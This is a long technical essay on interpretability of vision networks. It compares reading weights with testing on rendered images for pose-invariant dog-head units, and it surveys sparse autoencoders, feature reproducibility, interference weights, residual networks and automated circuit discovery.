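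Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five main layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. She took ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong activations, and trained on about 5 billion sets of activations. One unit in mixed3b responded more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

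The result for the double-curve unit 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, was less clear-cut. The unit split into two single-curve features and another double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty strength λ, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve ones strengthened. This supports her earlier suspicion that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also shows that the penalty strength can determine whether two cases share a feature.

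Bozoukov's autoencoders for mixed4a to mixed4e keep only the 32 largest feature activations, so their loss is the reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty. He set the decoder's weights to the transpose of the encoder's to reduce the number of features that never activate. Besides the animal features that led to a shared face feature, he found colour features in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d and features for particular species in the 5×5 branches of mixed4d and mixed4e. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common part detectors are.

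Gorton also studied mixed5b in a later blog post. According to Bozoukov, she found interpretable features in its polysemantic units and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. This is encouraging because images optimised for single units in mixed5b tend to be collages without a clear subject.

### One feature per part or one per view

The penalty that separates cars from dogs may also separate the views of a dog's head. Suppose a layer stores "dog head" in direction *h*, "facing left" in *l* and "facing right" in *r*, all of length 1 and at right angles:

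left-facing head = h + l

right-facing head = h + r

An autoencoder with features for *h*, *l* and *r* needs two active features for each head, with values that add up to 2. An autoencoder with one feature along *h + l* and another along *h + r* needs only one active feature, with a value of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the heads perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the smaller total. The second autoencoder has no pose-invariant feature, even though the layer contains a pose-invariant direction, *h*. Keeping only the largest features has a similar effect, because the second autoencoder needs to keep one feature for each head instead of two.

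*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same problem for broad and narrow concepts. Activating both a parent feature and its child is penalized more than activating the child alone, so the parent may not activate on some of the cases it covers. Finding only single-view features is therefore weak evidence against a pose-invariant unit. The result could be the opposite if *l* and *r* are very small compared with *h*, because ignoring them then reduces accuracy only slightly.

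Bozoukov's left-facing and right-facing animal features roughly fit this calculation, since they come from mixed4b, which also contains the pose-invariant candidate 4b:418. But autoencoders don't always split a part by direction, as the combined face feature in mixed4c shows.

Pose varies continuously, and more than two features may respond to it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied continuous properties such as age and temperature in a language model. They found that autoencoders often "tile" such a property with features that each respond to a limited range of values. Some features covered narrower ranges than necessary, and some ranges were covered by several features. If this also happens with dog heads, one feature might respond to heads turned about 30° and another to heads turned about 60°, with no single feature responding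 to every angle.

To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Features for different views of one head should rarely be active at the same position. But the same is true of features for dog heads and cars, so a tester would need further evidence, such as a later unit that responds to both features.

In vision transformers, a part can also break up across space. These networks divide an image into patches, and an ordinary autoencoder treats each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, showed that shuffling the patches doesn't change its loss, so training has no reason to prefer a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. Their remedy writes each feature's value as the sum of a smooth part and a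 local part, and adds a penalty when the smooth parts of neighbouring patches differ:

added penalty = (μ / 2) × Σ over neighbouring patches of (difference between their smooth parts)²

A second penalty discourages the local part from varying smoothly. On synthetic data with known features, the method recovered them better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its features covered regions more completely, although the reconstructions lost some fine detail. The method should help with a dog head that covers several patches, but it doesn't join different views, because the penalty compares neighbouring patches in one photograph and the two profiles of a dog are usually in different photographs.

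There seems to be no published test of a vision model's sparse features on objects turned through known angles. The rendered heads used to test single units would work here too. The tester would run them through the network, encode the activations with the autoencoder, and plot a tuning curve for every feature that responds to heads.

| Tuning curves | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| One feature stays active at every tested angle and for every breed | A pose-invariant part feature |
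| Features peak at different angles and take over from one another | One feature per view |
| Different breeds activate different features, each from all sides | One pose-invariant feature per breed |
| Many features are active at every angle, with irregular curves | No clean feature for the head or its pose |

Repeating the test with several values of λ would show whether the answer belongs to the network or to the settings of the autoencoder.

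### Different runs, different features

Two autoencoders with the same settings but different random starting weights learn different features. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats sparse features only as candidates, which may be unstable, split or mixed.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this matters for the network's behaviour. Li trained five autoencoders for each layer and matched their features by direction. The test was to subtract a feature's contribution from the layer, record the change *δ* in the network's output, and then do the same with the matching feature from another run, giving *δ′*:

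error = Σ (size of δ′ − δ)² / Σ (size of δ)²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A matching feature that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much barely passes.

| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
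| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes aren't due to chance. But the lowest score comes from the middle layer of DINOv2, which is discouraging for part detectors if they are concentrated there, as they are in InceptionV1. That layer's autoencoders were also the least sparse, with about 552 active features per patch, compared with 76 in the last row, so better autoencoders might reproduce more of its features.

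The number of features seems to matter as well. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2, autoencoders with 6,144 features passed on 41% of pairs, compared with 70% for those with half as many. Tiling could explain some of this. One run might divide the poses of a head at 0° and 60° and another at 30° and 90°, and both could reconstruct the layer equally well. Bhalla and colleagues give this as a possible reason for unstable features. If they are right, a tester should check whether the whole group of head features reappears in another run, not just whether each feature does.

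Reproducibility is still worth testing even when features have plausible labels. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights. Their features could get high scores from automatic labelling, although few reappeared from one run to the next.

The runs also have to start from different directions. Archetypal autoencoders, which build each direction as an average of real activations, seemed stable in runs that had all started with the same directions, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) pointed out in *Ablating Archetypes*. When they used random starting points on a language model, the archetypal version's directions ended up about twice as far apart between runs as those of an ordinary autoencoder.

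### Clear images, small effects

A feature can also have convincing top images but hardly affect the network's answer. Sharma trained an autoencoder on the last convolutional stage of a ConvNeXt that recognises 70 families of aircraft. He chose eight features whose strongest patches showed recognisable structures, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings.

For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most, then either blurred a 3×3 block of positions around each patch or removed the feature from the whole image.

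| Change | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur around the feature's strongest patch | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur around a random patch | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The features clearly mark important regions, but no single feature decides the prediction. Blurring a region removes everything in it, while a landing-gear feature is only one of many clues to the type of aircraft. It can therefore be a genuine part detector even if the prediction survives without it. Removing it also had a larger effect than removing a random feature.

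The top images were a bigger problem for the labels. All 50 of the strongest patches for one feature labeled "landing gear" came from Boeing 737s, and some showed the engine area rather than the landing gear. The label is therefore too broad, because it covers other aircraft, and too narrow, because it leaves out the engine area.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, found much larger effects in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. He looked for the feature most closely associated with each class, then used its direction to reduce the classifier's weights. With *c* for the feature's contribution to a unit and α for the strength of the edit:

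new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α × |c|)

Suppressing the "church" feature in the ResNet cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other classes. A large α removes a unit's influence completely, including its contribution to any other features that use it, so this edit is less selective than Sharma's. But adding an offset along the feature's direction, without changing the weights, worked about as well.

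The main difference is probably the kind of feature. Flovik's network distinguished only ten classes, all very different, and the church feature represented a whole class. A "tower" feature, which responded to churches and to petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, behaved more like a part detector. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because churches have other distinctive parts. The effect of removing a dog-head feature could also depend on what else is visible, so for each pose a tester should compare photographs of whole dogs with photographs that show only the head.

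## Why arguments from weights may scale better

The claim in *Zoom In* that arguments from weights "will continue to be easy to apply" to high-level features takes up only a couple of sentences. Olah and colleagues didn't defend it at length, but the rest of their work suggests an argument like this:

1. Controlled images don't exist until someone makes them, and each new kind of object needs new ones.
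2. More abstract features vary in more ways, so the number of combinations to test multiplies.
3. The weights already exist.
4. Once the units in one layer have reliable labels, a researcher can understand a unit in the next layer by reading its few strongest connections.
5. The same patterns of connections recur, so the researcher can often recognise a pattern instead of working it out again.

If all of this is true, testing a unit with images takes more effort the more abstract its feature is, while reading its weights takes about the same effort at every level.

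### Abstract features and larger networks

"Scaling" could mean moving to more abstract features in the same network, or moving to larger networks. The 2020 essay argues only that arguments from weights scale to more abstract features. Its circuits come from InceptionV1, which the journal Distill considered small enough for a group effort. In his talk that year, Olah listed very large models as an open question. He suggested either finding larger structures that group many circuits, or studying only the differences between a new network and one already understood.

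Larger networks are harder to analyse because the number of connections grows faster than the number of units. Doubling the channels in two neighbouring layers doubles the number of units but quadruples the number of connections between the layers. A larger network could in principle make up for this by giving more features a unit of their own. Zimmermann and colleagues gave this as one reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret, but they found no such benefit in their experiments.

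### What each test costs

Suppose a tester renders ten dog-head models from 12 azimuths and 5 elevations, under 4 kinds of lighting:

12 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 2,400 images

Adding five backgrounds raises the total to 12,000. For the drawn curves, two properties (orientation and curvature) were enough for a useful heatmap.

The layers mixed4a and mixed4b have 512 channels each, so there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs of channels between them. If only ten inputs matter for each channel in mixed4b, a researcher could cover the whole layer by reading the weights for 5,120 pairs, or about 2% of the total.

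| | Rendered objects | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for one unit | Ten models of the part, plus distractors | Labels for about ten inputs |
| Material to examine for one unit | 2,400 images | Ten small maps |
| Preparation for a unit that detects another part | New models | Labels for any inputs that don't have one yet |
| Whole layer, if each unit needs its own test | About 1.2 million images | 5,120 maps |

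The last row makes rendering look worse than it is. Running an image through the network gives the activations of every unit in every layer, so the same 2,400 dog heads can test all 2,896 channels in the mixed4 layers. Testing fifty kinds of part would take 120,000 images, less than a tenth of the ImageNet training set. This takes little computing, and a library of 3D objects is as reusable as a set of labels.

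The tester also doesn't need to try every combination. Starting from one standard image and changing one property at a time takes 1 + 11 + 4 + 3 + 9 = 28 images. This would miss interactions, such as a breed that activates the unit only from the side, but a random sample of a few hundred combinations should reveal the large ones. The tester still has to make realistic objects and good distractors for each new part. Image generators have made this easier since 2020, though they give less control over pose.

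### Errors in the labels

Reading the weights is easy only if the inputs are already labeled correctly. Olah's slides describe reverse engineering a network as "two not at all easy steps": understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights between them. The claim that weights are easy to use applies only to the second step.

The team had finished much less of the first step in the deeper layers. Olah estimated that 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units were understood, including about 80% of early vision. If "early vision" means the 1,056 channels of the first five layers, those layers contain about 845 of the understood units. That leaves around 2,150 understood units among the nearly 9,000 deeper ones, or 24%. At that rate, only two or three of the ten strongest inputs to a unit in mixed4b would have reliable labels. The team had evidently done better for dog heads, since they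 had labelled the left-facing and right-facing detectors.

An explanation that relies on many labels can be doubtful even if each label is probably right. If each of ten labels has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 90% per label, it is about 35%. One wrong label could change the conclusion about pose. For example, if the "left-facing head" input also responds to frontal heads, a unit that seems to combine only the two profiles will respond to frontal heads too.

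Defenders can reply that errors need not build up from layer to layer, because researchers check each label against photographs and optimised images as well as weights. A wrong label may also show up as a weight map that makes no sense. The hand-written network in *Curve Circuits* is good evidence for this reply. Researchers set its weights from their account of several layers, and it still approximated the natural curve units. But for a dog-head unit, the reply holds only if researchers test every important input with images, which is part of the work that arguing from weights was supposed to avoid.

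### How many connections matter

The small weights that researchers skip could, as *Visualizing Weights* warns, hide "a very important and subtle story", especially in polysemantic units.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, tested how few connections a unit needs. They treated each kernel, the small grid of weights between two channels, as one connection. For each photograph, they calculated the map of activations that each kernel produces, then scored the kernel by its effect on the chosen unit:

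score = average over positions of |kernel's activation × change in the unit per small change in that activation|

They removed the lowest-scoring kernels and compared the unit's activations before and after on 2,000 photographs. They did this for 60 channels in each of several networks, including an Inception model. Choosing kernels by scores that took the photographs into account preserved the activations better than choosing them by weight size alone.

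Hamblin and colleagues removed all but 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to one AlexNet unit, conv3:56, through the earlier layers, and its activations were still highly correlated with the original ones. The unit's optimised image looked complicated, but the 13 kernels mainly detected a magenta dot on one side of the receptive field. Other units changed after far fewer removals. A few connections can therefore explain some units well, but choosing them requires images as well as weights.

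A high correlation could also hide a failure on one pose. The 2,000 photographs included two from each ImageNet class, so only about 200 showed dogs, and even fewer showed a dog's right profile. Someone pruning a dog-head unit should compare the activations for each pose separately.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the importance of individual connections more directly. They broke a one-layer language model into connections between readable elements, such as pieces of words, and estimated how much removing each connection would raise or lower the model's error. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. For example, the largest direct connection from "IN" to a possible next piece of text supported "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

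They estimated that 2.4% of the connections would provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would provide 99%. For a unit with 512 inputs, those shares would be about 12 and 70 inputs. This is only a rough guide to a vision network, and it assumes the researcher picks connections by measured benefit rather than size. Still, it suggests that ten inputs may be enough to explain the main part of what a unit does, but not all of it.

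### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Polysemantic units make even a single strong weight hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A positive weight might exist because cat faces help to detect cats, and its effect on the other 24 pairs might be an accident that other weights correct.

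If a unit has five meanings and so does each of its ten inputs, there are 250 pairs of meanings to consider instead of ten. A path through three such units has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. The effort of reading weights therefore grows quickly unless someone separates the meanings first.

Hamblin and colleagues used photographs to distinguish the circuits behind two responses of a single unit. Unit Conv5:9 in a version of AlexNet responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to metal. Each pruned circuit kept the intended response and lost most of the other. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead split the same photographs at random into two mixed groups, the resulting circuits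 were nearly the same.

As with the clusters in PURE, though, separate circuits can detect related subjects. A unit that responded to circles had separate circuits for arcs at different angles, sharing less than 10% of their kernels, while arcs of different sizes at the same angle shared a circuit. The same method could test the union of left and right profiles in a dog-head unit. Pruning for each profile should give circuits that share few kernels in the layers with the mirrored pathways, and pruning for frontal heads would show whether they have their own circuit.

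### Interference between clean features

Replacing polysemantic units with cleaner features solves only part of the problem. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that when two layers store features in superposition, the weights between those features also interfere with one another.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose a network has to pass three features through two units without changing them. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. If they are spaced evenly, 120° apart, the connection between any two is the cosine of the angle between them:

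connection of a feature to itself = cos 0° = 1

connection to either of the others = cos 120° = −0.5

The −0.5 affects the output, but it isn't part of any useful algorithm. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the car feature inhibits the dog-head feature for a reason, when it does so only because the two features share space.

In this example, interference is easy to spot because it is smaller than the real connections. In a more realistic model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference and real connections overlapped in size. The researchers called their results preliminary but thought interference might be "the fundamental bottleneck" for understanding whole networks through their weights. They had recently turned to tracing how a language model handles one input at a time, largely to avoid this problem. This was a change of emphasis for Olah, who had led the 2020 essay,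 though he still regarded reading whole networks as the more ambitious goal.

Other researchers have tried to make weights easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contained recognisable concepts with few connections between them. Sparser weights made the models less capable, but making the models larger improved the trade-off. The interpretability company Goodfire has instead split an existing language model's parameters into simpler components. Its method looks for components that still reproduce the model's behaviour when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove.

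Both approaches support the idea that weights can be a good way to understand a network. They also suggest that the original weights are often too hard to read, even for people who know what the features are.

### How much recurring patterns help

Olah and colleagues compared a family of rotated units to the same function copied throughout a computer program, which a reader has to understand only once. To test whether they were only imagining such families, they trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and forced half its units to come in 16 rotated copies. In mixed3b, the network learned counterparts of several families they had already found, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. This was a successful prediction, although the network classified images very badly because they had not tuned it.

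Recurring families save less work in deeper layers. A family of ten rotated curve detectors requires one explanation instead of ten, while a mirrored pair of head detectors requires one instead of two. Families therefore help least with abstract features, where arguments from weights are supposed to have their greatest advantage.

More general patterns, such as a union over cases, can recur at any depth. Boundary detectors combine two directions of change, much as the dog-head unit combines two profiles. A researcher who recognises this pattern knows which connections to look for, but not which cases the unit combines or whether they include the front view.

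Finding the families also takes work. Olah and colleagues did it partly by looking through units one by one. Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) automated this for mixed3b by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder on transformed images. The method sorted features into families and measured how each responded to the transformations. It should work for flipped heads too, but software can't simply turn a head towards the camera in a photograph.

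### Residual networks

The picture of eyes and snouts becoming heads, and heads becoming dogs, fits InceptionV1 better than it fits some later networks. A residual network, or ResNet, adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input:

output = ReLU(input + change computed by the block)

A channel can therefore carry the same feature through several blocks, with small changes along the way. According to *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), a new level of representation corresponds to a stage of several blocks, not to each layer. In one 50-layer ResNet, a filter kept roughly the same response across three blocks but gradually took in more of the surrounding context.

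This makes the strongest connections less informative. Suppose a head channel has an activation of 100, of which 60 comes from the first block in a stage and 20 from each of the next two. The weights in the last block explain only a fifth of the activation. A researcher would have to read all three blocks, and the explanation might be a series of small corrections rather than a list of parts.

Residual networks don't only refine, however. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found that the early layers tended to learn new representations and the higher ones to refine them. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked at individual channels. He made one image that strongly activated the channel at the block's input, and another that strongly activated the same channel in the change computed by the block.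 He then compared how the channel's final output responded to each:

mix ratio = response to the input's image / response to the block's image

A high ratio means that the input's feature passes through, and a low ratio means that the block replaces it. When the ratio is near 1, the output responds to both the input's feature and the block's. The last block and the blocks that shrink the grid mostly replaced features, while the ratios in the other blocks varied more. In several of those other blocks, channels that passed their input through had smaller weights in the block, so the weights help show where refinement is slight.

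Some mixed channels also resemble a union over cases. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), Longon found that about 18% of the channels in each of two blocks seemed to combine a small version of a feature from the input with a larger version from the block. He held these channels at their average activation and tested the network on enlarged photographs. Accuracy fell slightly more than when he did the same with other channels, even after he corrected for the difference on ordinary photographs.

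This partly answers the objection, because it suggests that residual networks can build invariance by combining cases. But it concerns size, not pose, and Longon identified the channels with optimised images rather than by tracing their weights. He recommended checking whether the small and large versions have matching circuits. For now, there is less reason to expect that a few connections from the previous layer will explain a unit in a residual network, but weights may still be useful there.

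### Which evidence answers which question

Testing a unit on images covers only the cases that someone includes, while its connections may reveal a case that nobody thought of. But a strong connection may go unused, or another may cancel it, so the weights show only what could drive the unit. Its responses to images show what actually does.

| Question about a dog-head unit | Best evidence | Main weakness |
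|---|---|---|
| How strongly does it respond to a head turned 60°? | Rendered heads | The renders may not look enough like real dogs |
| How often do other things activate it? | Random photographs | Rare cases may not appear |
| Does it combine separate detectors for left and right? | Incoming weights | The inputs need correct labels |
| Does it have to treat every image and its flip alike? | Incoming weights | The weights and the inputs must be almost exactly symmetrical |
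| Could an unexpected object activate it? | Incoming weights, then images of that object | Interference can look like a real connection |
| Does the network use its response? | Outgoing weights, then removal of the unit | Other units may make up for the loss |

The weights are therefore most useful for deciding which images to test. If one of the strongest inputs is a car detector, the tester should add cars to the distractors. If none of them detects frontal heads, the tester should render the front view first.

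## Finding circuits automatically in current vision models

Olah's team read InceptionV1's weights largely by hand, which few groups could repeat for every new network. Automated circuit discovery replaces most of the reading with a search. The researcher supplies some images and a quantity to explain, such as the network's score for "beagle" or the activation of one dog-head unit. A program then takes four steps:

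1. It treats the network as a graph. The nodes are channels, learned features or whole blocks of a layer, and the edges are the connections between them.
2. It scores each edge by its effect on the chosen quantity.
3. It keeps the edges with the highest scores.
4. It runs the network with only those edges working normally and compares the result with the full network's.

### Two ways to score a connection

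An intervention measures an edge's effect directly by changing the value passed along it, for example to zero, and recording how much the chosen quantity changes. This requires a separate run of the network for every edge. Multiplying the activation by the gradient, as PURE does for the inputs of a single unit, takes less compute because a few backward passes can score a very large number of edges.

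A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so the two scores can disagree. In the toy dog-head circuit, the right-facing pathway was R′ = ReLU(r − l). Suppose a head turned somewhat to the left gives l = 3 and r = 1. R′ is 0 and stays 0 if l changes slightly, so the inhibition from the left-facing detector gets a gradient score of 0. Removing that inhibition would raise R′ to 1. A gradient search could therefore miss the inhibition between the two pathways.

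### Faithfulness, completeness and size

The usual tests compare the circuit with the full network and with an "empty" one in which every node has a neutral value, such as its median activation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the standard formulas. Writing *m* for the quantity to explain, *G* for the full network, *C* for the circuit and ∅ for the empty network:

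faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(G without C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Faithfulness should be near 1, because a faithful circuit can perform the task by itself. Completeness is the share of the original performance that the rest of the network retains without the circuit, so it should be near 0. Papers often report 1 − completeness so that higher is better. Size is the share of the network's edges or nodes that are in the circuit. It matters because the whole network always has a faithfulness of 1.

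In an invented example, a search for the "beagle" circuit keeps 20 of a network's 1,000 edges. The photographs show 90 beagles facing left and 10 facing right, and the circuit contains only the pathway for left-facing beagles.

| Photographs | Full network | Empty network | Circuit alone | Network without circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 facing left | 10 | 2 | 9.6 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
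| 10 facing right | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| All 100 | 10 | 2 | 8.92 | 3.7 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

The results in the bottom row look fairly good, even though the circuit is nearly useless for beagles facing right. Studying pose with these measures requires calculating them separately for each pose.

### Circuits made of channels

*Automatic discovery of visual circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at automation. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025), the program takes a few example images, scores connections across layers by activation times gradient, refines the scores repeatedly and returns one circuit for whatever the examples have in common. Kwon and colleagues objected that a single circuit merges several concepts and stays close to the network's classes. If a tester used photographs of dog heads, the circuit would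 probably mix the left-facing and right-facing pathways, and someone would then have to separate them.

Their own method starts from one photograph and returns many circuits. It picks every channel whose activation for that photograph ranks in the top 1% across the dataset, then works forward from each one. Two channels in neighbouring layers, a source *s* and a target *t*, count as connected if both of these are high enough:

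sensitivity = max(0, activation of t − activation of t with s set to zero)

overlap = share of the top images for s that are also top images for t

The program divides each sensitivity by the sum of sensitivities across all possible targets. The overlap occurs because a channel can affect another channel with an unrelated meaning.

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set channels to zero and recorded the network's output score, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs.

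| Channels set to zero | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Those in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| As many outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| As many at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that the networks depend on. Kwon and colleagues call this faithfulness, but the definition above requires running the circuits alone, and they removed them instead. The comparison with random channels also somewhat favors the circuits, because the search starts from unusually active channels, and silencing those would do more damage even if the connections between them were wrong. In ResNet50's last block, the 2024 method was slightly better than theirs at ranking the influential individual connections first.

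The method recovers object parts. One circuit in ResNet50 represented wheels and was common to photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, which is close to what a part detector should do. Kwon and colleagues didn't test viewpoint, and their scores would miss some of the relevant connections. Setting negative sensitivities to zero discards all inhibition, including any between left-facing and right-facing pathways. The overlap score is also low for detectors that each supply only one of the cases an invariant unit combines. If the top 100 images for an invariant unit divide evenly among four kinds of head, a detector for one kind can share at most 25 of its own top 100 with that unit, whereas a channel that merely passes fur on to another fur channel could share nearly all of its top 100 with that channel.

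### Circuits made of learned features

Vision transformers mix more meanings in each unit than convolutional networks do, so the residual replacement model uses features from sparse autoencoders as its nodes. These features come from the residual stream, the running total for each image patch to which every block adds its output. The researchers trained autoencoders on all layers of three transformers (a standard ViT trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and CLIP) and labelled about 6,600 features by hand.

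To find a circuit, the program picks the *k* features in the last layer that matter most for the answer, then the *k* in the layer before that matter most for those, and so on back to the start. The score for an edge from feature *u* to feature *d* is:

importance = (change in m per small change in d) × (change in d per small change in u) × (u − median of u)

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so correcting the backward pass made a large difference. The table gives results for the standard ViT on 1,500 ImageNet images, as percentages averaged over circuits of different sizes. "Causality" is how much a circuit's later features weaken when the researchers remove the earlier ones.

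| Circuit | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Features, basic search | 64.9 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
| Features, scored by edges to chosen features | 74.2 | 93.4 | 48.6 |
| The same with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 99.6 | 54.5 |
| Neurons, same full method | 61.4 | 94.2 | Not measured |

With the full method, faithfulness was 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, which is high for circuits that take a few seconds per image. The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because even random features score 78%. Presumably the network stops working properly when it loses almost any large set of features.

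This method also finds object parts. A feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. In the circuit for "freight car", features for wheels, containers and graffiti fed the feature for the whole car. The graffiti feature reflected a spurious correlation in the training photographs. Removing it made the network better at telling freight cars from graffiti alone, and barely changed overall accuracy on ImageNet.

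A curve circuit in the same ViT is more relevant to the claims made in 2020. In this circuit, colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and curves and lines into a more complex curve detector. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same way, although the two architectures have little in common. This is decent evidence that some circuits recur across architectures, at least near the input.

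Pose is harder to study here because the program averages each feature over all patches. The average shows that a snout and an eye are present, but not where they are. The weight maps into 4b:418 were informative because they showed the two kinds of head on different sides of the window. Another feature, in layer 3, responded to the left side of objects, but this does not make it a pose feature, since the left side of a dog in a photograph may hold its head or its tail, depending on which way the dog faces.

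Autoencoders describe what a layer contains, and a transcoder goes further by imitating what a block does. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders to predict the output of each MLP block in CLIP, the part of a layer that processes every patch separately. In their cross-layer version, sparse features *z* from a layer and all the layers before it contribute to the prediction for layer *j*:

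predicted output of block j = Σ over i ≤ j of (z from layer i × decoder weights from i to j)

If the prediction is good enough, the transcoder can replace the block, and its contributions are simple sums that someone can inspect. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced more and more blocks, working back from the last layer, and measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. CLIP takes its final answer from a summary token, an extra list of numbers, so they tried replacing the blocks both for that token alone and for all tokens, including the patches.

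| Blocks replaced, of 12 | Summary token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The right-hand column matters more for part detectors because a part such as a dog's head occupies patches. Errors there build up once the replacement reaches the earlier layers. On a different set of images, the predictions were also weakest in the middle-to-late layers.

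Chatzoudis and colleagues used the transcoders to work out which layers contribute to the final block's output. Removing the most important layer's contribution cut accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions left accuracy unchanged. These results concern only layers, and the researchers left the discovery of concepts to later work. So far the method has not identified object parts or shown how the network handles viewpoint.

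### Circuits made of whole blocks

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, went back to interventions and adapted a method from language models. Their nodes are attention heads, which move information between patches, and MLP blocks. For each photograph they use a second version in which software has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. Every edge outside the circuit then carries what it would have carried for the version without the object:

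input to a node = Σ over circuit edges of (signal from the original) + Σ over other edges of (signal from the version without the object)

This is a better neutral value than zero, which may never occur in normal use. The program tries removing one edge at a time, and permanently removes it if the score for the correct class barely drops. The researchers then test the finished circuit on classification accuracy. The search optimised a different measure, which makes it harder for a circuit to pass just because it was optimised for the test.

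Testing every edge is feasible only because the graph is small. The researchers made it smaller by letting all the heads in a layer share one input node. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 2,000 edges of the types they list. InceptionV1 has over a hundred times as many channel pairs between mixed4a and mixed4b alone. The researchers tested the method on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and on a version of CLIP, and report circuits that preserve performance and are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods.

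The graph is small, but each node is very large. A single MLP block in a ViT-B has 3,072 hidden units, which could include any number of head detectors. The method recovers circuits for classes, so it can show that block 6 passes important information about beagles to block 9, but not whether that information represents a head or depends on which way the head faces.

Żukowska and colleagues also studied how written words can mislead CLIP, which may answer "pizza" when someone puts that word on a photograph of a dog. They searched for the edges that carry this effect, then subtracted the corresponding direction from the activations, which helped defend the model. In a model trained on images and text together, a visual feature may therefore respond to an object's written name as well as its appearance. A tester who studies dog heads in CLIP should add pictures of the words "dog" and "head"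 to the distractors.

### Searching for the handling of pose

There seems to be no published search of this kind on images of heads at controlled angles, but the existing tools would allow one. The obvious design, comparing a left profile with the same head seen from the front, fails if the unit is invariant, because the unit then responds almost equally to both images. This leaves almost no difference for a circuit to explain, and the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero.

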